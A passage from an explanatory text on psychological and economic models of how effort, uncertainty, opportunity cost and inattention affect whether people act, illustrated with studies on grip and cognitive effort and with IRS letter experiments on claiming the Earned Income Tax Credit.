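With the parabola, the first fifth of the effort takes only 0.12 credits off the offer and the last fifth takes off 1.08. With the hyperbola, the first fifth takes off 1.5 credits and the last fifth 0.18. The difference matters to an office that wants to shorten its forms. If the parabola is right, cutting the longest form by a fifth raises acceptance from 50% to 75%, while removing the little work left in a short form barely raises it. If the hyperbola is right, cutting the longest form by a fifth raises acceptance by only four percentage points, while removing the little work left in a short form raises it from 82% to 95%.

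The formulas also differ in how effort combines with reward. At a given effort level, the parabolic formula subtracts the same number of credits whatever the offer, while the others subtract the same percentage. If the offer doubles to 8 credits and k stays the same, it is worth 5 credits at full effort under the parabolic formula and 2 under the others.

When the alternative is doing nothing, with a utility of zero, softmax combined with the hyperbolic or exponential formula predicts that at least half of people will act, however hard the task, because these formulas never give a value below zero. Chong and colleagues did not face this problem because the alternative in their study was one credit for very little work. Predicting that 2% of people will answer a letter requires a formula in which effort can outweigh reward, such as one that subtracts effort from reward.

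### Physical and mental effort

Researchers had often assumed that effort reduces the value of a reward the same way delay does. People usually discount delayed rewards hyperbolically, so an extra week matters more to someone who would otherwise be paid today than to someone who already has to wait a year. Klein-Flügge, Kennerley and colleagues (2015), in *Behavioral Modeling of Human Choices Reveals Dissociable Effects of Physical Effort*, tested the assumption with 23 people. On one day, participants chose between sums of money they could earn by gripping a device for 12 seconds, at forces up to their maximum. On another day, they chose between sums delayed by up to 75 weeks.

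The hyperbola fitted the choices about delay best. For choices about effort, a curve that falls slowly at first, then steeply, and then levels off did better, predicting 84% of them compared with 77% for the hyperbola. A parabola also did clearly better than the hyperbola for effort. How much people minded effort was unrelated to how much they minded waiting.

In a second experiment, 14 people chose between a fixed sum for no effort, either 40p or £2, and a larger sum for gripping the device. Klein-Flügge and colleagues adjusted the larger sum until each person was indifferent between the two, which let them measure how value fell with effort without assuming a formula. For 10 of the 14, value fell slowly at first and faster as the effort increased. A benefit claim involves both effort and delay, since the work comes now and the money comes later. If these results carried over, the first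 few minutes of paperwork would take little off the value of claiming, while the first few weeks of waiting would take off a lot.

But paperwork is mostly mental effort, and the curve for mental effort may be different. Chong and colleagues compared physical and mental effort in 34 people. For physical effort, participants held a grip for 14 seconds at 8% to 33% of their maximum strength. For mental effort, they watched streams of characters, also for 14 seconds, and had to switch their attention between streams one to six times. They were offered 2 to 10 credits for the effort.

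As a group, people accepted about as many offers for mental effort as for physical effort. But when Chong and colleagues fitted the formulas to each person's choices, the parabola described physical effort best and the hyperbola mental effort. People who strongly disliked one kind did not reliably dislike the other.

Later experiments on mental effort have not settled how value falls as effort increases. Białaszek, Marcowski and Ostaszewski (2017), in *Physical and cognitive effort discounting across different reward magnitudes*, found that a power function fit best for both physical and mental effort. Depow, Lin and Inzlicht (2022), in *Cognitive effort for self, strangers, and charities*, found that value fell in a straight line as mental effort increased.

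One likely reason for the disagreement is that mental effort has no natural unit. Chong and colleagues counted switches of attention, and Białaszek and colleagues counted sums. A parabola in E is a straight line in E², so the shape of the curve depends on how the experimenter numbers the levels of difficulty. An office can't apply any of these curves to pages of a form. It would have to find out how responses change with the number of pages.

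### Larger rewards and uncertain ones

Białaszek and colleagues wanted to know whether effort matters less when more money is at stake. They asked 114 people to imagine earning 80, 400 or 3,000 Polish zloty by squeezing a gripping device, or by adding up four-digit numbers, between 30 and 150 times in half an hour. The participants first did some squeezes and sums to learn what the work was like. Then, for each offer, they showed how small a sum they would take instead for no work. The power function that fitted best was

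value = A − lE^s,

where A is the payoff, l measures how much the person minds the work, and s sets how quickly the cost grows as the work increases.

According to the curve fitted to the median answers, 150 squeezes reduced the value of 80 zloty by about 40% (32 zloty), 400 zloty by 19% (74 zloty) and 3,000 zloty by 9% (273 zloty). The amount lost rose with the payoff while the percentage fell, so neither a fixed fee nor a purely proportional discount describes the answers.

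Subtraction may still be correct if people subtract effort from the utility of money and each extra zloty adds less utility than the one before. For example, if utility is the square root of the amount of money, the same 150 squeezes subtract 2.0, 1.9 and 2.6 units of utility at the three payoffs, which is close to a fixed amount. However, the payoffs were imaginary, and people may judge the effort of earning 3,000 zloty differently when they really have to do the work.

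Rewards are often uncertain, whereas the work is not. Spry, James and colleagues (2026), in *Effort and substance use*, studied 100 people, many of them smokers or former smokers, who chose between an easy and a hard button-pressing task. The easy task took 30 presses with the index finger and could earn $1. The hard one took 100 presses with the little finger and could earn up to $4.30. Even if they finished, people received the money with a probability p of only 12%, 50% or 88%, which they knew in advance. One of the formulas that Spry and colleagues fitted is

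value = R × p^h − kE,

where h sets how strongly the odds affect the person.

Suppose h is 1, a successful claim is worth 4, and the effort of filling in the form lowers the value of claiming by 2. If the woman thinks her claim has an 88% chance of success, claiming is worth 1.5, and softmax with β = 1 gives her an 82% chance of claiming. If she thinks the chance of success is 12%, claiming is worth −1.5 and her chance of claiming falls to 18%. The effort is the same in both cases, but she expects to get much less for it in the second.

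People also work for things other than money. In *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the subjective value of information* (Goh, Bennett and colleagues, 2021), 26 people could squeeze a device to learn the result of a lottery early, but they couldn't change the result. They were less willing to squeeze as the required force rose, and more willing when the result was uncertain or when they were likely to have won. So a pensioner might check whether she is entitled to a benefit partly out of curiosity, and avoid checking if she expects the answer to be no.

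### Working for other people

People sometimes make an effort for others, as when a daughter fills in the form for her mother or someone responds to a charity's appeal to help strangers. Depow and colleagues studied this kind of effort in two experiments, with 51 and 47 people. Participants repeatedly chose between an easy arithmetic task for a small reward and a harder one for a larger reward. In some rounds they earned money for themselves, and in others for a charity they had picked. In the second experiment, they also earned money for another student they did not know.

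Effort influenced their choices four to five times as strongly as reward did. That ratio depends on the rewards and levels of difficulty in the experiment, so it does not mean that halving the paperwork for a benefit would get more people to claim it than doubling the money would. But a forecaster who looks only at the size of a reward can miss most of what decides a choice.

People chose the harder task most often for themselves, less often for the charity and least often for the stranger. In the fitted model, they minded effort more when working for others (a higher k), and their choices were less consistent (a lower β). Both differences could have the same cause. Suppose people subtract the cost of effort and give another person's reward a weight w, which is less than one. Then

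β(wR − kE) = βw × (R − (k/w)E).

A researcher who leaves w out will estimate a sensitivity of βw and an effort cost of k/w. If people care half as much about a stranger's reward as about their own, β will seem to halve and k to double when they work for the stranger, even though they may find the work no harder and choose no more erratically than when they work for themselves.

### A cost that changes

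In *Worth the work?*, Burrell, Pastor-Bernier and Schultz (2023) had two macaque monkeys choose between rewards that required different amounts of physical effort. Subtracting a cost predicted the monkeys' choices better than parabolic or exponential discounting did, but the cost of a given effort depended on how much effort the monkey had made before. So k was not fixed in these monkeys, although we have so far treated it as fixed for each person.

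People may be more put off by effort when they are tired. Massar, Csathó and Van der Linden (2018), in *Quantifying the Motivational Effects of Cognitive Fatigue Through Effort-Based Decision Making*, describe experiments in which people looked for a fault in an electrical circuit. They could check several circuits, or save effort by checking only one, at a higher risk of failure. Tired people chose the easier option more often than rested people did. However, Massar and colleagues also mention a study that found no significant correlation between how tired people felt and how steeply effort lowered the value of rewards for them.

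If people do find acting harder when they are tired, they could respond differently to the same letter on a weekday evening than on a Saturday morning. Softmax can allow for this by using a separate effort value for each occasion, but the modeller then needs to know when people open their post.

### Choosing how hard to work

The experiments described so far fixed the amount of work and let people decide only whether to do it. Someone who fills in a claim form also decides how carefully to do it. She can check her savings against her bank statements or guess, but a careless claim may fail. In *The expected value of control*, Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013) proposed that people choose how much mental effort to apply by weighing its likely benefits against its drawbacks.

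*Computational Link Between Motivational Factors and Cognitive Deficits in Depression* (2026) gives a version of the formula:

U(f) = V(success) × P(f) + V(failure) × (1 − P(f)) − ηf.

Here f is the amount of effort, P(f) is the person's estimate of her chance of success with that much effort, and η is the disutility of each unit of effort. She picks the f that makes U largest.

For example, suppose a successful claim is worth 20, a failed one is worth nothing, and each hour of work costs 5. Suppose also that her chance of success after f hours is a(1 − exp(−f)), where a is her chance if she worked without limit. The benefit of a little more work equals its cost when 20a × exp(−f) = 5, so the best choice is f = log(4a).

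- If she thinks a thorough claim is sure to succeed (a = 1), she works for 1.4 hours and has a 75% chance of success.
- If she thinks even a perfect claim has only an even chance (a = 0.5), she works for 0.7 hours and her chance is 25%.
- If a is 0.25 or less, she never starts.

Halving *a* cuts her chance of success to a third, because she also works less. A softmax model that treats effort as fixed would not capture this. It can predict how many people send in the form, but not how well they fill it in.

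Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, tested the theory by varying the reward for good performance and how far the reward depended on performance. As the theory predicts, people put in more mental effort when the reward was larger and when it depended more on how well they did. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment* (2025) describes studies in which people worked faster when good performance earned a reward, and more slowly and carefully when poor performance brought a penalty. Softmax doesn't capture this difference, because gaining £10 and avoiding a £10 loss can add the same amount to the utility of acting, and the formula has no term for how quickly or carefully a person acts.

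Softmax can treat a careful claim, a careless claim and no claim as three options, but its prediction then depends on how many levels of effort the modeller lists. Effort can vary by small steps, and listing ten nearly identical levels of care would raise the predicted chance of claiming, just as ten printed copies of a web address did.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025) found that online chess players think longer about a move when further thought is worth more. *Cost–benefit considerations have limited effect on the decision to exert cognitive effort* (2022) found that costs and benefits had only a limited effect on how people chose between strategies for real programming tasks, where one strategy may take more thought than another. People who fill in a form once a decade get less practice at judging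 how much care is worthwhile than chess players or programmers do.

### When people give up

Motivational intensity theory, which the psychologists Jack Brehm and Elizabeth Self developed, gives a simpler rule. Its premise is that people avoid wasting effort. As *Effect of Brain Stimulation on Effort Is Task Dependent* (2025) explains, someone who knows how hard a task is puts in as much effort as it requires, unless that is more than success is worth to her, in which case she stops trying. If D is the effort that the task requires and M is the most that success would justify, then

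effort = D if D is at most M, and 0 otherwise.

Effort is also zero if the task is impossible. The same rule follows from the expected value of control if the chance of success jumps from 0 to 1 when effort reaches D, because the best choice is then either exactly D or no effort.

The theory implies that a larger reward won't make people try harder at a task if they know how hard it is and already think it worth doing. It will only raise the level of difficulty at which they give up. If they don't know how hard the task is, they can't match their effort to it, and they work harder the more success matters to them. Softmax with an effort cost doesn't distinguish between tasks whose difficulty people know and tasks whose difficulty they don't.

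Researchers who test the theory often measure effort through its effects on the heart and blood vessels. *Effects of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on effort during a working-memory task* (2021) describes work by Michael Richter and colleagues in which effort rose with difficulty, then dropped when the task became extremely hard.

This pattern fits motivational intensity theory, but softmax can produce a similar one on average. Suppose β is 1, a reward is worth 4, and a task of difficulty D takes D units of effort, which are subtracted from the reward. Multiplying D by the share of people who take on the task gives an average effort of 0.95 when D is 1, 2.2 when D is 3, and 1.3 when D is 5. Under the theory, each person's effort should drop suddenly, but if people have different limits, the group average will fall gradually, as it does under softmax.

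Comparing clear and unclear tasks is therefore a better test. *Clarity of task difficulty moderates the impact of the explicit achievement motive* (2021) made this comparison using grip force and found that the effect of people's desire to achieve on how hard they squeezed depended on whether the difficulty was clear.

Moods provide another test. *Affective Influences on the Intensity of Mental Effort* (Gendolla, 2025) reviews 25 years of experiments and concludes that feelings influence effort by changing how demanding a task seems. If a low mood makes a form seem harder, the theory predicts that the woman will try harder at an easy form and give up sooner on a difficult one. In softmax, a higher effort cost always makes her less likely to act. Gendolla is reviewing his own line of research, so the review is more reliable on what the theory can explain than on how it compares with its rivals.

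### Working to a deadline

Deadlines seem to change how people treat effort. In *Neural and computational mechanisms of effort under the pressure of a deadline*, Pisauro, Pollicino and colleagues (2026) gave people eight rounds to reach a goal. In each round, participants chose between an easy option with more coins and a hard option with fewer coins. The more effort they made, the closer they came to the goal. If they had not reached it after the eighth round, they lost all the coins they had collected.

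Pisauro and colleagues defined deadline pressure as the share of the work still to do divided by the number of rounds left. Someone with three quarters of the work left and six rounds to go has a pressure of 0.125. With the same work left and three rounds to go, it is 0.25. In the model that fitted best, the value of an option was

R + γ × pressure × E,

where γ measures how strongly the person responds to pressure. The formula has no effort cost, and under pressure an option becomes more attractive the more effort it requires.

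The result held in three studies, with 30 people in a brain scanner, 15 in a laboratory and 40 online. Participants avoided effort as usual in a similar task without a goal, and did so again once they had reached a goal in the original task. Some secondary findings did not replicate. For example, the people in the scanner made more effort in the first four rounds than in the last four, but those online did not.

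In a fourth study, 30 people traded coins for progress without having to exert themselves, and deadline pressure influenced them in much the same way. People under deadlines therefore seem to want the progress rather than the effort itself. A modeller can still treat effort as lowering an option's value, and add progress as something that raises it.

Pisauro and colleagues tested such a model, and it fitted less well than the one without a cost. But the comparison was uneven, because the model with a cost had to use the β estimated from the task without a goal, while the winning model could use a new one.

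The winning formula must also fail at some point. Even the strongest squeeze the task offered, with a favourable draw, covered only about 26% of the work. Once pressure rose above 0.26, the goal could no longer be reached, yet the formula keeps making effort more attractive as pressure grows. Motivational intensity theory predicts that people will stop trying at that point. Pisauro and colleagues leave it to future research to find out what people do when they realise they can't reach a goal. An office that sets a closing date for claims would want to know, because a date that hurries some people along may persuade others that they are already too late.

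### What else she could be doing

Filling in the form also takes time that the woman could spend on something else. Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed that the feeling of effort reflects such opportunity costs, meaning the value of whatever else a person could do with the same mental abilities. *When do we experience effort?* (2026) rejects this account but notes that it has the advantage of covering both mental and physical effort.

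*The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* (2025) gives a formula for the opportunity cost of time:

value = (r − ρt) × T / (T + t).

The activity brings a reward r and takes time t. Before the next such opportunity, the person spends time T on other things, which earn her ρ an hour. The first factor subtracts what she would have earned elsewhere. The second converts the result into the reward that would be just as good if it took no time.

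Suppose a form takes two hours and brings £30, and the woman spends eight hours on other things for every form. If those other things are worth £10 an hour to her, the form is worth (30 − 20) × 8/10 = £8. If they are worth £16 an hour, the form is worth −£1.60. The form is equally long and dull in both cases, so a model with a fixed effort cost and a utility of zero for inaction would give her the same chance of claiming.

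The relative-utility account can handle this by giving inaction a higher utility when the woman has better things to do. Including the same loss in the effort cost would count it twice. Opportunity costs are then consistent with softmax, but they are a reason to find out what people do instead of acting.

The theory also makes predictions about how effort feels and when people act. *Feeling the force* (2018) describes one of Kurzban and colleagues' predictions, that hard mental tasks feel more effortful than easy ones because they leave less room for daydreaming. *Opportunity cost determines free-operant action initiation latency and predicts apathy* (2023) reports two experiments on timing, using a game in which the price of fish determined how much the players' time was worth. When time was worth more, people started their actions sooner, even actions that earned them nothing. Someone with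 empty afternoons may therefore give up little by filling in a form and still take a long time to start, and softmax does not describe this delay.

*Physical effort and task errors influence the choice for cognitive offloading* (2025) points out that many experiments can't distinguish a dislike of effort from a dislike of losing time, because the harder task also takes longer. In the button-pressing task that Spry and colleagues used, a hard round lasted about 30 seconds and an easy one about 15, and people had 20 minutes in total, so someone who picked the easy task may have wanted to fit in more rounds. Klein-Flügge and colleagues and Chong and colleagues made every level of effort last equally long, so time alone cannot explain why their participants turned down harder work.

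People may also fail to think about the value of their time. Dilip Soman reported that reminding people of opportunity costs, or teaching them about these costs, made them treat time already spent more like money already spent. *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, a preregistered replication, found neither effect. The replication was about past spending, so it does not refute Kurzban and colleagues' account of effort. But it suggests that a letter pointing out how little time a form takes, compared with what it could earn, may not change how people value that time.

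### When people value effort

People climb mountains and do crosswords, so effort doesn't always make an option less appealing. A model can represent a taste for effort with a negative k, but researchers often rule out negative values in advance. Spry and colleagues, for example, restricted k to between 0 and 10, so their model could not have identified anyone who preferred the harder task for its own sake.

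People can apparently learn to like effort. If hard work repeatedly leads to a reward, the work itself may become rewarding, which psychologists call learned industriousness. *The pleasure of effort* (2025) reviews the evidence. In early studies, rats and children who had been rewarded for a hard task later worked harder and longer than those who had been rewarded for an easy one. In more recent experiments, researchers measure people's effort from the response of their heart and blood vessels, and pay them more for greater effort, however well they perform. Afterwards, these people are more willing to take on demanding tasks. A softmax model with a fixed penalty for effort predicts no change, because the earlier rewards make the later tasks neither easier nor better paid.

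Some people who choose hard tasks may not find them hard. In the two experiments of *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* (2021), people strongly preferred the easier of two tasks, but some sometimes picked the harder one, especially when they could earn more. How much the harder task slowed a person down helped predict whether they would pick it. For such people, k may be positive as usual and E lower than the experimenter assumed.

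Sometimes discomfort, rather than effort, puts people off. In *Mental effort and discomfort* (2018), people rated both while doing a demanding memory task. The ratings were closely related, but discomfort tended to rise during the task while effort fell, and only discomfort predicted whether people were willing to do it again. If the same is true of claiming a benefit, a short form with embarrassing questions could deter more people than a long one without them.

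Effort can also make people value its result more. *The Effect of Perceived Effort on Reward Valuation* (2020) describes an experiment by Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills in which women had to read sexual material as an initiation before they could listen to a group discussion. Those who read very embarrassing material rated the group more highly than those who read mildly embarrassing material.

The usual explanation is that people who have gone through something unpleasant persuade themselves it was worthwhile. In a subtractive model, by contrast, more effort always leaves less value. But the rise in value comes only after the effort, so it can't explain why anyone fills in a form for the first time. It might make a woman who has already struggled through the form more willing to renew her claim.

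## Perceived utility and attention

In most of the effort experiments, people knew how hard the work was and what it paid before they chose. A woman who gets a letter about a benefit has to guess both, if she reads it at all. She may ignore a worthwhile offer because she wrongly decides that it isn't worth the trouble, or because she never considers it. The difference matters to the office that sent the letter because a better description of the benefit can persuade only people who look at it.

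### Misjudging the offer

How good claiming seems to the woman is its perceived utility. When a claim may fail, a simple formula for this is

perceived u(claim) = (believed chance of success × believed benefit) − believed cost.

Suppose a claim has a 90% chance of success, the benefit is worth 10 units of utility and the effort of claiming subtracts 2. The utility of claiming is then 7, compared with zero for doing nothing, and softmax with β = 1 predicts that nearly everyone will claim. But if a woman believes the chance is 20%, the benefit is worth 5 and the effort subtracts 3, her perceived utility is −2, so the model predicts a 12% chance that she will claim. The table shows what happens if a letter corrects some of her beliefs.

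| What the letter corrects | Perceived utility | Chance of claiming |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2 | 12% |
| The cost | −1 | 27% |
| The benefit | −1 | 27% |
| The chance of success | 1.5 | 82% |
| The chance of success and the benefit | 6 | 99.8% |

Because the formula multiplies the chance by the benefit, learning the true benefit adds only 1 to her perceived utility while she still expects to fail, but 4.5 once she knows she will probably succeed. An office could test a letter that states the amount, see little change and wrongly conclude that people don't care about the amount.

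In *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, Bhargava and Manoli (2015) surveyed about 3,000 people online and several hundred at tax preparation clinics about such beliefs regarding the Earned Income Tax Credit. The credit tops up the incomes of low-paid workers in the United States, and about a quarter of eligible people fail to claim it. People with low incomes tended to underestimate both their eligibility and the size of the credit, but they did not expect the claim form to take long. If these answers are accurate, the mistakes are mostly in the first two terms of the formula, and telling people that the form is quick should do little to increase claims.

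### Deciding whether to look

The woman could correct her beliefs by reading the letter carefully or ringing an adviser, but that takes effort too. The economist Christopher Sims introduced the theory of rational inattention, in which people choose what to find out by weighing how useful the information would be against the effort of getting it.

Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, apply the theory to someone choosing among a few options.

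1. She starts with beliefs about what each option might be worth.
2. She chooses what to find out, and how accurately. The cost is λ times the amount by which she expects to reduce her uncertainty, which the model measures as entropy.
3. She picks the option that looks best, given what she has learned.

One can think of her as asking a series of yes-or-no questions, each of which costs her something. Matějka and McKay proved that if she does this as well as possible, her choice probabilities are

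P(i) = P₀(i) × exp(v(i)/λ) / (sum of P₀(j) × exp(v(j)/λ) over all options j).

Here v(i) is what option i is really worth, and P₀(i) is how often she would pick it on average across all the situations she thinks possible. If the options look alike to her in advance, every P₀(i) is the same and cancels out, leaving softmax with β = 1/λ. Otherwise, the formula is softmax with a constant added for each option, as in the earlier model where habit was a constant, but here the constants come from her beliefs and the cost of information.

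Claiming a benefit and doing nothing rarely look alike in advance, so for a letter the constants matter. Suppose that claiming is worth 2 if the woman is entitled and −1 if she isn't, because the work is then wasted. Doing nothing is worth zero, λ is 1, and she believes that she is entitled with probability g. Maximizing her expected utility minus the cost of information gives

P₀(claim) = g / (1 − exp(−1)) − (1 − g) / (exp(2) − 1),

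with 0 or 1 in its place if the result falls outside that range.

| Believed chance of being entitled | Claims if entitled | Claims if not entitled |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 12% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 64% | 8% |
| 50% | 95% | 48% |

Plain softmax with the true utilities would give an entitled woman an 88% chance of claiming in every row. In the rational inattention model, she never checks whether she is entitled if she thinks the chance is below 9%, and she claims without checking if she thinks it is above 67%.

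The office has to change what she expects before she starts reading, because if she isn't going to look, making the benefit more generous and explaining this on page two won't affect what she does. If she already knew that a successful claim was worth 4 instead of 2, she would find it worth looking into unless she thought her chance of being entitled was about 1% or less.

The model also deals with the problem of duplicates. If the woman knows that two ways of claiming are equally good, even if she doesn't know how good, she treats them as one option, so adding the second does not raise her chance of claiming.

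### Testing rational inattention

The theory implies that adding a new option can make people choose an old one more often, because the new option gives them a reason to find out more. No random utility model allows this. Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested this prediction with 28 students, who saw screens of 100 red and blue balls. Each screen was equally likely to have 49 or 51 red balls. There was no time limit, so students willing to count could always get the right answer.

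The students earned points that raised their chance of winning $20. One option paid 50 points for certain. A second paid 52 or 55 points if there were 51 red balls, and 30 or 40 if there were 49. With only these two options, students had little to gain from counting. When there were 51 red balls, they chose the second option only 28% of the time, even though it paid more.

Dean and Neligh then added a third option, which paid 100 points if there were 49 red balls and nothing if there were 51. Counting now made a big difference to what students could earn, and those who found 51 red balls could use that information to choose the second option. When there were 51 red balls, students chose the second option 56% of the time, twice as often as before. Its share barely changed when there were 49. The sample was small, but the share with 51 red balls rose in all four versions of the payoffs.

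A second experiment, with 52 people, tested how strongly attention responds to rewards. Participants said whether there were 49 or 51 red balls, and a correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points towards a $40 prize. Accuracy rose with the reward, as the theory predicts, but only from 67% to 75%. The two answers were equally likely to be right and paid the same, so Matějka and McKay's formula reduces to softmax, with the reward as the difference in utility. Fitting the formula to the 67% accuracy at 5 points predicts almost perfect accuracy at 95 points, while fitting it to the 75% accuracy at 95 points predicts 51% at 5 points.

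Differences between people could explain some of this. If some people always count and others always guess, the group's average accuracy will rise slowly with the reward. But individuals also mostly departed from the formula in this direction. Dean and Neligh made 221 comparisons of one person's accuracy at two reward levels. Accuracy rose significantly less than the formula predicts in 66 of them and significantly more in 8. *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy* also reports that people respond less to incentives than the model implies.

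A third experiment tested the prediction that people with strong enough beliefs don't look at all. Dean and Neligh told 54 people that one of two answers had a 60%, 75% or 85% chance of being correct. Dean and Neligh used each person's accuracy when the answers were equally likely to predict who would stop looking and always give the likelier answer. Only about 30% of those people did so, compared with 0% to 13% of the others. The model correctly predicted who was more likely to stop looking, but overestimated how many would.

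Another weakness of the entropy cost is that it makes all facts with the same consequences equally hard to tell apart. Suppose a benefit is open to anyone with savings below £10,000. In the standard model, a woman with £9,900 finds it no harder to work out that she qualifies than a woman with £200. In a fourth experiment, though, people had to say which of two colours was in the majority, and they made more mistakes when there were close to 50 of each.

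Dean and Neligh found that their data were best fitted by a more general cost that lets accuracy respond more slowly to rewards and makes similar numbers harder to distinguish. Later papers propose other costs with one or both of these features. Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2025), in *Modeling information acquisition via f-divergence and duality*, replace the exponential in the formula with other increasing functions, which allows a much wider range of responses to rewards. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) starts from a cost of telling neighbouring states apart and derives S-shaped curves like those found in perception experiments.

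These experiments suggest that people look harder when more is at stake, but much less so than the simplest version of the theory predicts. A reward 19 times as large raised accuracy by eight percentage points. If people treat letters the same way, a larger benefit will get only a few more people to read them carefully.

### Options that people never consider

In rational inattention, the woman knows that claiming is possible and decides how much to find out about it. She may instead have no idea that she could claim, or have thrown the letter away with the advertisements. Models with a consideration stage allow for this by splitting the chance of acting in two:

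P(act) = P(consider) × P(act if considered).

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, propose a simple model of this kind. A person notices each option i with probability γ(i), independently of the others, and picks the best option she has noticed. If she notices none, she ends up with the default option, such as leaving a shop without buying anything. The probability of picking i is therefore γ(i) times the product of 1 − γ(j) over every option j she prefers to i.

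Suppose a woman can claim by form or by telephone and prefers the form. She notices the form with probability 0.3 and the telephone line with probability 0.2. She fills in the form 30% of the time, rings 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% of the time and otherwise does nothing. If the office closes the telephone line, she still fills in the form 30% of the time, because she rang only when she had overlooked the form. The Luce rule would predict a rise to 35%.

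Choices alone can reveal how much attention each option gets, if the office varies which options it offers. Add a home visit, which she notices with probability 0.1, and suppose that the office sends out letters with each possible pair of options. The share who do nothing is 56% with the form and the telephone, 63% with the form and the visit, and 72% with the telephone and the visit. Manzini and Mariotti show that

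γ(form) = 1 − √(0.56 × 0.63 / 0.72) = 0.3.

This works only if the other options in a letter don't affect how likely she is to notice the form. Manzini and Mariotti defend the assumption as a natural starting point. They also prove that if attention can depend on the other options without restriction, the model fits every possible set of choices.

In this model, people do nothing only if they notice none of the options. If a letter offers one way to claim a benefit and 2% of people claim, the model implies that only 2% noticed the option. The model is too strict for a benefit that some people consider and reject. Using softmax for the second stage is more realistic, but then the same response rate can result from low attention and high utility, or the reverse.

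The earlier calculation assumed that everyone considers the offer, so a 2% response implied a utility of −3.9. The table compares that case with three others that also give a 2% response. The second-to-last column shows the predicted response if the utility of acting rises by 1 (with β = 1), and the last column shows it if twice as many people consider the offer.

| Consider the offer | Act if they consider it | Utility of acting | Response to a better offer | Response to twice the attention |
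|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | −3.9 | 5.3% | – |
| 10% | 20% | −1.4 | 4.0% | 4% |
| 4% | 50% | 0 | 2.9% | 4% |
| 2% | 100% | positive, no noise | 2.0% | 4% |

If the office sends 1,000 people the better offer, it should get about 53 responses if everyone considers it and about 29 if only 4% do. The office can tell these cases apart only if it knows that the offer has improved by one unit, because with full attention an improvement of 0.4 units would also raise the response rate to 2.9%. As in the earlier habit model, larger improvements would reveal a ceiling on the response rate, here the share of people who consider the offer.

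Attention and utility may also depend on each other. A better offer can lead more people to look at it, as in models of rational inattention, especially if the amount is printed where they can't miss it. The fixed percentages in the first column would then be wrong, and the response would rise by more than the table shows.

### Staying with the same insurer or electricity company

Economists have tried to separate inattention from reluctance in markets where contracts renew by default. Benjamin Handel, in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (2013), studied a large American firm that made all its employees choose a health plan one year and afterwards let them keep it by default. Prices then changed substantially, but most people kept their plans, as if switching cost them about $2,000 on average. Like the constant for shared rides in the Boston travel survey, this figure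 probably combines several causes, including that people didn't look at the alternatives.

To tell these causes apart, a researcher needs something that affects whether people look but not what they choose once they do. A sudden rise in a woman's premium may prompt her to compare plans, but last year's price should not affect how she weighs the current ones. If people whose premium has just jumped switch more often than others who face the same current prices, the jump has probably drawn their attention.

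McFadden returned to the subject with Florian Heiss and other colleagues in *Inattention and Switching Costs as Sources of Inertia in Medicare Part D* (2021). Medicare Part D is the American prescription drug insurance programme for older people, who can change plans every year. McFadden and his colleagues fitted a model with separate stages for paying attention and for choosing, and found that inattention was an important reason why people kept plans that no longer suited them. Switching costs also played a part, particularly among people less able or willing to choose carefully.

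Ali Hortaçsu, Seyed Ali Madanizadeh and Steven Puller reached a similar conclusion about electricity in *Power to Choose?* (2017). After Texas opened its market to competition, households rarely looked for another supplier, and those that did still favoured the incumbent. A rival that cut its prices would first have to get households to look, and then overcome that preference.

### Letters about tax credits

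Bhargava and Manoli also ran a field experiment with the IRS, the American tax authority. They sent letters to 35,050 people in California who had filed a tax return for 2009 and appeared eligible for the tax credit, but had neither claimed it nor answered a first notice. Claiming was easy compared with similar benefits. Recipients had to sign a short worksheet and return it in a stamped envelope, and they stood to gain $511 on average.

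Of the people who got this second letter, 22% claimed the credit, which they had turned down or overlooked a few months earlier. Among Californians who got the first notice, 41% had responded. The second response rate would also have been 41% if everyone had the same chance of claiming each time, and almost zero if the non-responders were all sure not to claim. The result falls between these two extremes, which were described earlier for reminders. But many of the second letters were also easier to read than the first.

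Bhargava and Manoli randomly varied the letters to find out what kept people from claiming. Simplifying the material raised the response rate from 14% to 23%. The simpler notice fitted on one side of a page, with a headline and larger type, and the simpler worksheet left out questions whose answers were already in the recipients' tax records. Stating the maximum possible credit in the headline raised the response rate further, to 31%. In a softmax model, the simplification added 0.6 to the fitted utility of claiming and the headline another 0.4, although neither change increased anyone's credit.

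Correcting people's beliefs about the benefit may explain only part of the headline result. Some recipients saw a maximum of $3,043 and others $5,657, but the response did not consistently rise with the amount. A large figure may mainly have drawn people's attention, or recipients may have doubted that the larger one applied to them.

Other changes to the letters had no detectable effect. Some letters said the worksheet took less than 10 minutes and others less than 60, and some promised no penalty for honest mistakes. Others described the credit as a reward for hard work, or mentioned that four out of five people claim it. These results fit the surveys, in which people did not expect the form to take long or think that claiming carried much stigma.

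Later trials had a very different result. Linos, Prohofsky and colleagues ran six experiments in California in 2018 and 2019, with about a million observations in all (*Can Nudges Increase Take-Up of the EITC?*, 2022). They sent letters and text messages to low-income households that might be missing out on the federal credit or a newer state one. The messages varied in who sent them, how formal they looked, whether they gave an average or a personal estimate of the credit, and whether they offered help with filing. None had a meaningful effect on how many people filed a tax return or claimed a credit.

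The main difference was probably the work involved. The people in the earlier experiment had already filed a tax return, whereas many of those in the later trials would have had to file one to claim. If the woman in the first example put the burden of claiming at 15 instead of 3, correcting her beliefs about the benefit and her chance of success would raise the perceived utility from −14 to −6, and her chance of claiming would still be well under 1%.

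Lack of attention is a less convincing explanation, at least for the text messages. About 10% of the texts led to a click on the link, which Linos and colleagues consider a high rate. Many recipients may have ignored the letters, which had a rate of only about 1%, though that was partly because people had to type in the address. Distrust could also have played a part, because messages that offer free money look like scams. Someone who suspects a scam will put their chance of success close to zero, however large the credit.

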